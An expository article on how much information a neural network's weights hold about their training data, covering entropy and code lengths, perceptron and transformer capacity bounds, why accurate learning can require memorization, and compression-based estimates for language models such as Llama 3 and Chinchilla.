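# How much of its training data a neural network's weights store

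## What it means for weights to store data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on example data and adjusting them to reduce its errors. The trained network runs without that data. Someone who installs a language model, for example, receives the weights and a short program for using them, but no training text. How much of that text the weights store matters to the people whose private details or copyrighted work it contains, and the sizes involved make the amount hard to guess.

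Meta trained its Llama 3 family of language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The smallest model has 8 billion parameters and was also trained on the full 15 trillion tokens, according to Willison's *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. A computer stores each parameter as a fixed number of binary digits, called its numerical precision. At full precision, which is 32 digits or four bytes, 8 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes. Meta did not release the training text, but Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public collection with the same number of tokens, takes up 44 terabytes, nearly 1,400 times as much as the weights.

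The weights cannot hold all of the text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, calculated that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 0.07 binary digits of weights for each token of training text. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, called what remains of the documents a "hazy recollection". But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, got a later Llama model of that size to output almost all of a Harry Potter novel from its first few words. The model's recollection of at least that novel is not hazy. Reconciling the two accounts requires a unit of measurement that applies to both texts and weights.

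### From probabilities to bits

A language model takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and in English a token averages just under four characters. During training, a program runs the model over a stretch of text, looks up the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that raises those probabilities. This procedure, called next-token prediction, has no explicit step for storing a copy of the text.

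Probabilities convert directly into information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so that a one-in-two event carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." and suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives its tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Bits |
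|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| ferry | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| leaves | 1/32 | 5 |
| at | 1/4 | 2 |
| noon | 1/64 | 6 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, about one in a billion. Adding the bits gives 30, which is the sentence's code length, the number of binary digits needed to write the sentence with the model's help. Standard coding methods come within one or two bits of this length. Without a model, if all 128,000 tokens were treated as equally likely, each token would take about 17 bits and the sentence about 102. Training lowers the code length, averaged over the training text, so a language model is also a text compressor.

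The 72 bits saved come from information that is already in the predictor. Claude Shannon illustrated this with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon then wrote out the passage with a dash in place of each correctly guessed letter. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the whole passage from this reduced text, because the missing information is in the guesser. For a language model, that information is in the weights, so anyone who wants to decode the 30 bits needs the weights.

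Shannon chose a passage the guesser had never seen, so the saving in letters came from the guesser's knowledge of English and not from memory of the passage.

In the same paper, Shannon estimated how compressible English is. The entropy of a source of text is the average code length under the best possible predictor, one that uses the true probabilities: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over every text x that the source might produce. Entropy is a property of the source, not of any single text. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.7 bits per letter. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers it to 4.14, and accounting for pairs of letters lowers it to 3.56. Shannon estimated about one bit per letter when the predictor can use up to a hundred preceding letters.

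At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would shrink to roughly 7 terabytes. The figure is loose because much of the data was computer code, mathematics and other languages, but it is still more than 200 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model, so even perfect compression would not make the text fit.

A model can store a passage well and still have only a small chance of producing all of it, so small probabilities are often misread. Code lengths make them easier to interpret. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a model assigns every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%. Its chance of producing the whole passage is only about 0.5%, but it can encode the passage in fewer than 8 bits. Ordinary English of that length would take around 200 bits by Shannon's estimate.

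### Information about the training set

Let X stand for the training set and M for the finished weights. The information that the weights hold about the training set is the mutual information between the two:

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

The amount of information that weights hold about a training set X is the uncertainty about X before seeing the weights, H(X), minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If the training set is a record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, H(X) is 1,000 bits. A model that lists the first 300 tosses leaves 700 bits of uncertainty, so it holds 300 bits about its training set. A model that stores only the total number of heads holds about 6 bits.

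Entropy is hard to use in practice because it is an average over all the training sets that might have come up. A real model has had only one, and nobody can write down the probability of every other. Experimenters therefore usually work with the code lengths of actual texts to estimate the quantity that the formula defines.

### Memorization and generalization

Mutual information alone does not distinguish a model that has learned arithmetic from one that has learned a list of sums. A language model can correctly answer 7,512 when given 4,817 + 2,695, even if that sum was not in its training text, because it uses a general procedure. It would get the answer the same way if the sum had been there. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses examples like this to distinguish generalization from "unintended memorization". Another example is 2¹⁰⁰, which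 has 31 digits. Encoding them as a random string would take about 103 bits, but a model that can multiply needs almost none, so reproducing the digits exactly is poor evidence that the weights store them.

A network can sometimes learn a rule instead of storing each answer. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where only remainders after division by a fixed prime number count. (With the prime 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.) They trained the networks on half of all the possible problems and tested them on the other half. For the prime 113, the training half has 6,328 problems, and storing the answers as an arbitrary list would take about 43,000 bits. The smallest networks that got nearly everything right on both halves had slightly fewer parameters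 than Song and Ye estimated were needed to store such a list. To measure memorization alone, they had to remove the rule, so they trained networks on random answers.

In a small artificial language, the boundary between generalization and memorization can be given in bits. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses a language with 60 words in six categories of ten, and two permitted orders of categories for its six-word sentences. A model with no knowledge of the language needs 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training set, needs 20.93 bits. One bit specifies the order, and the rest pick one word in ten, six times. General knowledge of the language can't reduce the number below 20.93, so any further reduction on a training sentence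 is memory of that sentence. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.93 for both training and unseen sentences. In the smallest network, it stayed near that value. In the largest, it kept falling for training sentences but rose for unseen ones.

No one has the true grammar of English, let alone a full account of the world that English texts describe, so the usual substitute is a reference model, a second model that stands for general knowledge of such data. Suppose the sentence about the ferry takes 30 bits to encode under the reference model and 9 under a model that had a ferry company's timetable page in its training text. The 21-bit difference counts as memorization. This result depends on the choice of reference model. If the reference model is weak, the difference includes general knowledge, and if its training text also included the timetable, the difference leaves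 out real memorization.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, give the ideal version of this comparison. They imagine an observer who knows the distribution P that the data came from, meaning every regularity there is to know, but who has not seen the training set itself. What the weights still tell this observer is

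I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P)

which is the earlier formula with P known throughout. A learner that already knew P could ignore its training set, write down the best predictor directly and score zero on this measure, however good or large the resulting model. Whatever is above zero concerns accidents of the particular sample, such as noise, odd details, or a phone number.

### Three questions

When people ask how much of its training data a model stores, they may be asking any of the following:

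1. **Total capacity.** How much information can the weights hold at most?
2. **Training-set share.** How much of what they hold concerns the particular training examples, and not language and the world in general?
3. **Presence of one item.** Is this novel, this photograph or this medical record in there?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If Morris and colleagues are right that total capacity is about 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model can hold at most about 3.6 gigabytes of information about its training set, but this leaves open how much of that capacity ordinary training uses to store particular examples. Song and Ye found that some networks with ample capacity to memorize every answer learned the rule directly instead. The networks consistently memorized first and generalized later only at larger sizes.

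The training-set share is a total or an average, so it doesn't show how much of any one work the weights store. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At one bit per character, that is about 34 kilobytes, a millionth of the space that the 8-billion-parameter model occupies. The weights could hold the whole novel while the average over 15 trillion tokens stayed close to zero, so a low average is arithmetically consistent with a model reciting a book. Cooper and colleagues criticize earlier research for mostly reporting average rates, because copyright law generally applies to specific works. In their own tests, most models had memorized little of most books.

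Finding one item in the weights is little evidence of how much they store in total, since a recited novel accounts for only a millionth of the training data. Failing to find an item is even weaker evidence, because the weights can contain information that is out of reach. Brown and colleagues prove that for certain learning tasks an accurate model must contain a great deal of information about its training examples, but they add that the proof does not show whether anyone could recover those examples with a realistic amount of computation.

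Weights store a particular item if the model has memorized it, as defined in *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). A model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A prompt of a few words contains too little information to specify a novel, so if a model reproduces one from such a prompt, the rest of the information has to come from the weights. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected to claims of this kind that the output depends on the prompt, since one can find a newspaper's lead article on a toothpick too, given enough squinting, measuring and translating. But the instructions for reading the article off a toothpick would have to be about as long as the compressed article, because they supply its text.

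Mathematical limits and training runs on random data or invented facts are mainly evidence about a network's total capacity. Compression against a reference model comes closest to measuring how much of the training set the weights store. To test whether the weights store a single item, researchers try to extract the text, judge from the model's behaviour whether the example was in the training data, or try to remove it and check what is left.

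## Mathematical limits on how much weights can hold

A network's size puts a ceiling on its total capacity. A parameter with b binary digits can take 2^b values, so P such parameters have at most 2^(Pb) possible settings between them. If two training sets lead to the same setting, nobody who has only the weights can tell which of the two it was. In terms of mutual information,

I(X;M) ≤ H(M) ≤ Pb

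so P parameters of b bits hold at most Pb bits about their training set. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at full precision, this counting bound is just the size of the weights, 32 gigabytes. No architecture or training method can exceed it. Nor can compression, because compressed data still has to pick out one setting of the weights. The only condition is that the program that runs the network must not itself contain training data.

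The bound is loose because many settings of a network's weights produce identical behavior, and most produce gibberish that no training run would end on. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter, far below the 32 bits that a full-precision parameter takes up. A tighter limit has to account for what the network does with its weights, and the first such limits were for the smallest networks.

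### Two labels per weight

A perceptron is a single-layer network that multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. It stores an input's label, either +1 or −1, if it outputs that label when given the input. It does not store the input itself, so you need to supply the input again to get the label.

Suppose that coin tosses decide the labels, so that there is no rule to learn. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many such labels a perceptron can fit. With two weights, the count needs only a drawing. Each input is a point on a plane, and the weights define a line through the origin, with the +1 points on one side and the −1 points on the other. As the line turns through a full circle, the labelling changes whenever the line crosses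 a point, which happens twice for each point. N points therefore have 2N achievable labellings, out of 2^N conceivable ones:

| Inputs | Conceivable labellings | Achievable with two weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | 19% |

The share is exactly half when there are twice as many inputs as weights. Cover's formula shows that this holds for any number of weights d, provided that the inputs have no special alignment:

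C(N,d) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

Dividing this by 2^N gives the chance that N−1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. If N is 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up fewer than d times. By symmetry, the chance that it is heads is one half. For larger networks, the probability drops steeply near N = 2d. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit 1,900 random labels about 99% of the time, but 2,100 less than 2% of the time.

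Cover also points out that the number of random labels a perceptron with d weights can fit before one fails behaves like the number of coin tosses needed to get d heads, which averages 2d. Loosely, each weight lets the perceptron fit one label it would otherwise have got wrong. It would have got about half of the labels right anyway, so d weights are enough for about 2d labels.

Two random labels carry two bits, so Cover's limit is two bits per weight. This limit comes entirely from geometry, because his weights are real numbers with unlimited digits, for which the counting bound gives no limit. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the counting bound is one label per weight. Krauth and Mézard conjectured in 1989 that the true capacity in this case is about 0.833 labels per weight, and *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) proves that it is at most 0.847. If the conjecture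 is correct, replacing these binary weights with real numbers raises a perceptron's capacity only from about 0.83 labels per weight to 2.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived the same factor of 2 in the late 1980s using a different method, described in Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989). She calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings gets every label right. Each new label reduces that fraction, and the network reaches its capacity when it reaches zero. The calculation relied on physicists' methods that were not rigorous, but mathematicians have since proved the result for continuous weights, according to *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024).

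Gardner's method also gives the cost of storing labels robustly. Suppose that the total must clear zero by a margin κ, measured in units of its typical size for a random input. The capacity α in labels per weight is then given by

1/α = ∫ (t+κ)² e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) dt, from t = −κ to infinity

With no margin, the integral is one half and α is 2. With a margin of 1, α falls to about 0.52.

Hopfield networks store whole patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy, and larger margins help them restore more badly damaged patterns. Such a network has N neurons, each either on or off and each connected to all the others. It stores a pattern if the neurons, once set to that pattern, keep their values. Each neuron has to get its own value right from the values of the others, so each is a perceptron with about N weights. As Mézard explains, the best possible network of this kind therefore stores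 2N random patterns. That is 2N² bits in about N² weights, or two bits per weight again. Hopfield's original rule for setting the weights stores only about 0.14N patterns, so the training method can matter far more than the size of the network.

### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

In all of these results, capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, but some theorems seem to show much faster growth. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can store labels for N token sequences with roughly √N parameters. For a million sequences, that is about 1,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

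A million random yes-or-no labels carry a million bits, so by the counting bound, each of the 1,000 parameters must hold about 1,000 bits. Kajitsuka and Sato's construction matches this, since it needs about √N parameters with about √N bits each, or about N bits in total. With ordinary 32-bit parameters, the same million labels would need at least 31,250 parameters. The construction uses fewer parameters by storing more bits in each one, so the total number of bits stays the same.

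The construction builds on earlier work by Vardi and colleagues on simpler networks. The first part of the network turns each sequence into a single identifying number. These numbers divide the million sequences into about a thousand groups of a thousand. For each group, the network stores one long number whose binary digits are the labels, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rest of the network finds the number for the sequence's group and extracts digits until it reaches that sequence's label. The transformer is only 14 units wide, but it has on the order of a thousand layers.

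The inputs also have to be far enough apart for the network to distinguish them easily. Kajitsuka and Sato note that without this condition, by a 1997 theorem of Sontag, a network needs at least (N−1)/2 parameters to store N labels, however many digits each parameter has. That is at most about two labels per parameter, as for Cover's perceptron.

Kajitsuka and Sato proved that suitable settings exist but did not show that training would find them, and their construction suggests that it would not. Training software normally keeps each parameter to 32 bits or fewer, so it cannot represent a 1,000-digit parameter. Longer numbers alone would not solve the problem. Training adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which works when a small change has a small and steady effect. Here, a change large enough to correct an early digit also changes the later ones unpredictably.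 As the parameter moves across its range, the label in its last digit flips about 2^1000 times, so the local slope gives no useful indication of which way to go.

Perceptrons with continuous weights are a much easier case. The weight settings that fit all the labels form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Mézard notes that good algorithms can reach the full capacity of two labels per weight in this case, but that limiting the weights to +1 and −1 makes fitting the labels much harder.

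In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random facts and found that the width needed to store them all grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. This doesn't show that ordinary training can beat linear scaling, because most of the information must be in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each entity and contains 99% of the parameters. Outside that table, 4,617 parameters were enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each answer is one of the 16,640 entities, which takes about 14 bits, so the facts carry some 700,000 bits in total. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters can hold no more than about 148,000 bits. When every parameter is counted, the larger networks stored just over two bits per parameter.

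The number of patterns a modern Hopfield network can store grows exponentially with the length of a pattern. But the network keeps each pattern as a separate set of numbers, so the count of numbers it has to store grows in proportion to the number of patterns.

### Why accurate learning can require storage

A network that can store its training examples does not necessarily benefit from doing so, but Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for many kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to memorize. Textbook accounts of learning instead treat memorization as a failure to find the general pattern.

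Feldman's argument starts from the fact that categories have many subtypes, most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, and a collection of n photographs will include some subtypes only once. A subtype that appears once, such as an odd-looking heron, might account for about one in n of all future bird photographs, in which case memorizing its label will noticeably improve accuracy. It might also be so rare that it never comes up again. A learning algorithm can't distinguish these cases from one example. If it ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones too, so the best policy is to memorize all their labels.

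Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right only because that example was in the training set:

mem = Pr[correct label, trained with the example] − Pr[correct label, trained without it]

This measures how much an example affects one output, while mutual information measures bits in the weights. The benefit of memorizing depends on how common the rare subtypes are as a group. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels. Even a wrong label can be worth memorizing if the learner has no better guess for that subtype.

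Feldman cites results for differential privacy as evidence for the theory. Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits memorization by limiting how much any one example can change the distribution of the resulting model. Papernot and colleagues' private models recognized 98% of handwritten digits in a standard test, against 99.2% for the same models without the guarantee. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. These gaps fit the theory, but limited memorization may not be their only cause, because private training adds random noise that can also hinder the learning of general patterns.

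In Feldman's example, about 8,500 labels with ten possible values each take up only about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. The argument doesn't require the network to store the photographs.

Brown and colleagues constructed tasks in which the learner must store the examples themselves. One is an abstract version of next-token prediction. Each subtype has its own random string of d bits. A training example gives the name of the subtype and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped, and the learner has to predict the next bit. The cut-off in a test example may fall anywhere, so the learner might have to predict any bit. If it has seen only one example of a subtype, it must therefore store nearly all of that example. It also can't identify the flipped bits, so it stores those errors too.

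For the version without mistakes, they prove that a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must hold at least

(d+1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

bits about a lone example, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability p. With strings of 1,000 bits, the average example has about 500, and a learner within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy must keep at least 430 of them.

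The other task is an abstract version of image labelling. Every example is a list of d yes-or-no features. Each category fixes a small number of these, perhaps a few hundred out of 10,000, and leaves the rest to chance. A learner that sees only one example of a category cannot tell which features are fixed, so an accurate model has to retain information about thousands of irrelevant ones. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind. Just by querying the models, they recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of examples that were the only ones from their category.

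Both results depend on the data being scarce. If there are as many training examples as subtypes, and all subtypes are equally common, about 37% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. With twice as many examples, the share falls to about 14%, and with enough examples it reaches zero. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how the storage requirement falls as a learner sees more examples of the same subtype in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*.

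Their method relies on the fact that two examples of a subtype may be only weakly similar. Suppose that at most a fraction ρ of the information a model holds about its training examples is also information about a new case. An accurate model needs on the order of one bit about the new case, so it must hold around 1/ρ bits about the training examples. In their simplest task, where each example has d features, ρ is about 1/d for a single training example, so the model needs about d bits. Averaging n examples gives a better estimate of the subtype, so ρ rises n-fold and the model needs only about d/n bits. Ignoring constants, a model trained on one 10,000-feature example must hold about 10,000 bits about it, while a model trained on ten such examples must hold about 1,000 bits about all ten together.

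For Brown and colleagues' image-labelling task, the requirement falls much faster, by a factor of about four with each further example. If two examples of a category differ in a feature, the category doesn't fix that feature. Each new example therefore rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant features, and the learner needs to store a smaller share of the rest.

### How closely the constructed tasks resemble language

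Text has a long tail. Many people, places and events appear in only a few documents, and a model that predicts the next token about them has little other information to use. A language model represents passages of text as points in space, with similar passages close together. Feldman and colleagues argue that predicting the next token therefore partly means recognizing which cluster a passage belongs to, and that many clusters have only one or two training examples. On this account, unusual texts are the most worth storing. Brown and colleagues point out that unique examples are also the most likely to be sensitive.

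The main difference from real language is that the constructed subtypes are unrelated to each other. One random string doesn't help a model predict another, whereas a model that has read other timetables can predict most of a new one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is a great simplification. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it, as long as each example mixes useful and useless details that the learner cannot separate, but they do not prove this. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also says it is unclear how far the results apply to typical datasets.

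The theorems also apply only to learners whose accuracy is close to the best possible for the data they have. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model cannot be such a learner if its data is like Brown and colleagues' random strings, because the counting bound gives it room for less than half a percent of its training text, even at Shannon's rate of one bit per letter. Real text must be far more predictable from other text than those strings are, or the model must fall well short of the accuracy the theorems assume. Probably both are true, so the theorems help explain why a language model would store rare passages, but they don't give the number of bits that any real model stores.

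## Measuring stored information by compression

Researchers can use compression to measure how much information real models store. When a model encodes a text, the bits it saves come from its weights or from earlier parts of the same text. Using that saving to measure what the weights store also requires deciding how many bits to count for the model itself.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding is a standard way to turn a model's predictions into a compressed file. It represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the string AIXI, written in an alphabet of just A, I and X:

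1. For the first letter, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions. The letter is A, so it keeps the part from 0 to 0.45.
2. After an A, the model gives A a probability of 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2. The encoder divides the remaining range in the same way and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. The last two letters narrow the range further, to between 0.322 and 0.341.
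4. The encoder looks for a short string of binary digits that fits inside this range. A first digit of 0 means the lower half of the range from 0 to 1, a second digit of 1 means the upper half of that, and so on. The digits 0101010 mean the numbers from 0.328 to 0.336, which all lie inside, so the compressed file is 7 bits long. As ordinary text, AIXI takes up 32.

The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions. The number 0.328 lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. It also lies between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second letter is I.

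The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities, here about 0.019, and −log₂ 0.019 is 5.7. Rounding to whole digits adds at most two bits, however long the text is. A model that treated the three letters as equally likely would end with a range of width 1/81 and might need 8 bits. One that gave each correct letter a probability of 0.9 would end with a range of width 0.66 and need at most 2 bits. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file, and next-token training minimizes the size of this file.

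### Counting the weights

Delétang and colleagues compressed three files of one gigabyte each, containing English Wikipedia, small grayscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. They compared it with the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, with PNG, which is designed for images, and with FLAC, which is designed for audio. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original:

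| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (1 billion) | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

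The largest Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although its training data was text. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which are lower than the figures in its results table.) The model worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes and used regularities in the first part of each piece to predict the rest, so stored photographs and recordings are an unlikely explanation. The Wikipedia result of 8.3% is harder to interpret, because Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia. Some of the saving may come from memorized articles, but the result doesn't show how much.

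The last column includes the size of the weights, because decompression requires them. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total for one gigabyte of data is 140 times the original size. The small transformer, which was trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, ranks first in this column. Delétang and colleagues found that each file size has an optimal model size, which increases with the size of the file. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would need about a terabyte of similar text to overtake LZMA2.

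Training sets are larger than that. For a training set as long as Llama 3's, counting the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model would barely change the compression rate.

Counting every byte of the weights may also overstate how much information the model contains, since it assumes that every bit is used. Ordinary compressors can't measure how much of the capacity is used. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer, the file shrank only to 92% of its original size, but gzip can't detect that many different settings of the weights would work equally well.

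### Two ways to charge for the model

The minimum description length principle says that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of model and data together. The most direct version is a two-part code, which sends the weights θ first and then the data D, encoded with their help:

L(D) = L(θ) + L(D|θ)

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied this to image classifiers. They imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the images, while only the sender has the labels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so sending the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. The weights of an accurate network took 428 million bits at full precision. Published methods for shrinking networks reduced this to 14 million, which is still more than 80 times the size of the labels.

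A cheaper way to send weights is bits-back coding, which *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) credits to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp (1993). A network usually works about as well if its weights are slightly off, so sending every digit is wasteful. The sender instead picks a distribution β of acceptable values for the weights and sends a random draw from it. Both sides have agreed beforehand on a broader distribution α of plausible values. The receiver can work out which random bits the sender used to make the draw, so those bits can carry part of the message. After this refund, the weights cost

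KL(β‖α) = average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over draws from β

If the acceptable range for a weight is a sixteenth as wide as the plausible range, storing the weight takes about 4 bits instead of 32. With this method, Blier and Ollivier compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 89,000 bits, including the weights. But the network they used was small and classified fewer than 70% of new images correctly.

Their other method, prequential coding, never sends the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of labels before any training. Both sides then train their copies on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. Encoding the CIFAR-10 labels this way took 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the number needed without a model, and the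 final network was 93% accurate. The network's millions of parameters did not prevent compression, because the length of the message depended only on the network's prediction errors along the way.

The receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, so the message must somehow contain what the network learned. To estimate that part, Blier and Ollivier subtract what the same data would have cost with the final network:

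R = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | network trained on x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | final network)

On a graph of loss against the amount of data, the first sum is the area under the learning curve and the second is the area under a flat line at the final loss. R is the area between the curve and the line. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also takes this area as the description length of the final model.

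R measures different things depending on whether the final loss is computed on the training data or on new data. Suppose a network trains on 60,000 random labels from ten classes until it gets them all right. Earlier labels don't help predict later ones, so each takes 3.3 bits to encode when it arrives, or 199,000 bits in total. The final loss on the training labels is near zero, so R is about 199,000 bits, all of it memorization. The final loss on new random labels is at least 3.3 bits each, so R is zero or less. Estimates for language models generally use new text, so they measure information that helps predict text in general and mostly leave out memory of individual passages.

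Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that for the version that uses training data, R averaged over possible training sets is at least the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the images. The proof needs the network to fit its training labels well, and it can fail if the weights come close to identifying every label. Among 99 networks that they trained on a harder set of images, three fitted so poorly that R was negative, which no description length can be. A language model leaves much uncertainty about most of its training tokens, so the theorem probably doesn't cover it.

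### One trillion tokens

A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data, can stand in for the learning curve of a language model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N,D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in nats per token (one nat is 1.44 bits). Only the last term changes as a model of fixed size trains on more text, so subtracting the final loss cancels the other two.

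After a trillion tokens, the last term is 0.179 nats, or 0.259 bits. Its average over the whole run is higher by a factor of 1/(1−0.28), which makes it 0.359 bits. The difference is 0.1 bits per token, and a trillion tokens make that 10¹¹ bits, or about 12.6 gigabytes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general formula, in which B is 410.7 and β is 0.28:

area = β/(1−β) × B × D^(1−β)

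The estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Changing the exponent from 0.28 to 0.30 lowers the estimate to 0.6 × 10¹¹ bits. The calculation also treats the law as the learning curve of a single run, but Hoffmann's team fitted it to the results of many runs.

The area can't be a count of the bits in the weights, because the formula does not contain the number of parameters. For the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, it gives about 7 × 10¹¹ bits, or 88 bits for each parameter of the 8-billion-parameter model, but each parameter has at most 32 bits. Even allowing for error from extrapolating the law so far, some part of the method must overcount.

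One reason is that the sender has to send a fact again each time it appears until the model learns to predict it. If a fact takes 20 bits to state and the model starts to predict it only after 1,000 appearances, the sender sends 20 bits each time. This adds 20,000 bits to the area, although the weights might need only 20 bits to store the fact.

Finzi and colleagues say that the subtraction is only a heuristic, because both code lengths are upper limits on the true quantities and the difference between two upper limits is not itself a limit. They also use a stricter method called requential coding, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model generates. Many different texts would teach the student equally well, so the message doesn't have to specify a particular one, and its length depends only on the gap between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This method produces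 an actual code for the student's weights. In their experiments, the prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones.

Even an exact measurement of a model's description length would not show how much training text someone could recover from it. Description length is the length of the instructions for rebuilding the model, and those instructions might be entirely about grammar, arithmetic and common knowledge. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which uses a closely related measure, specifies that "information absorbed" refers to better prediction and not to any particular content. Finzi and colleagues discuss the extreme case of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its weights hold megabytes of information about good play, but there is no collection of human games to recover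 because it did not train on any.

### Learnable structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues use these methods to divide the information in a dataset into two parts. Among all programs that could predict the data within a fixed amount of computing time, they choose the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with it. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", or learnable structure, and the length of the encoded data is the information that remains unpredictable within that computing time.

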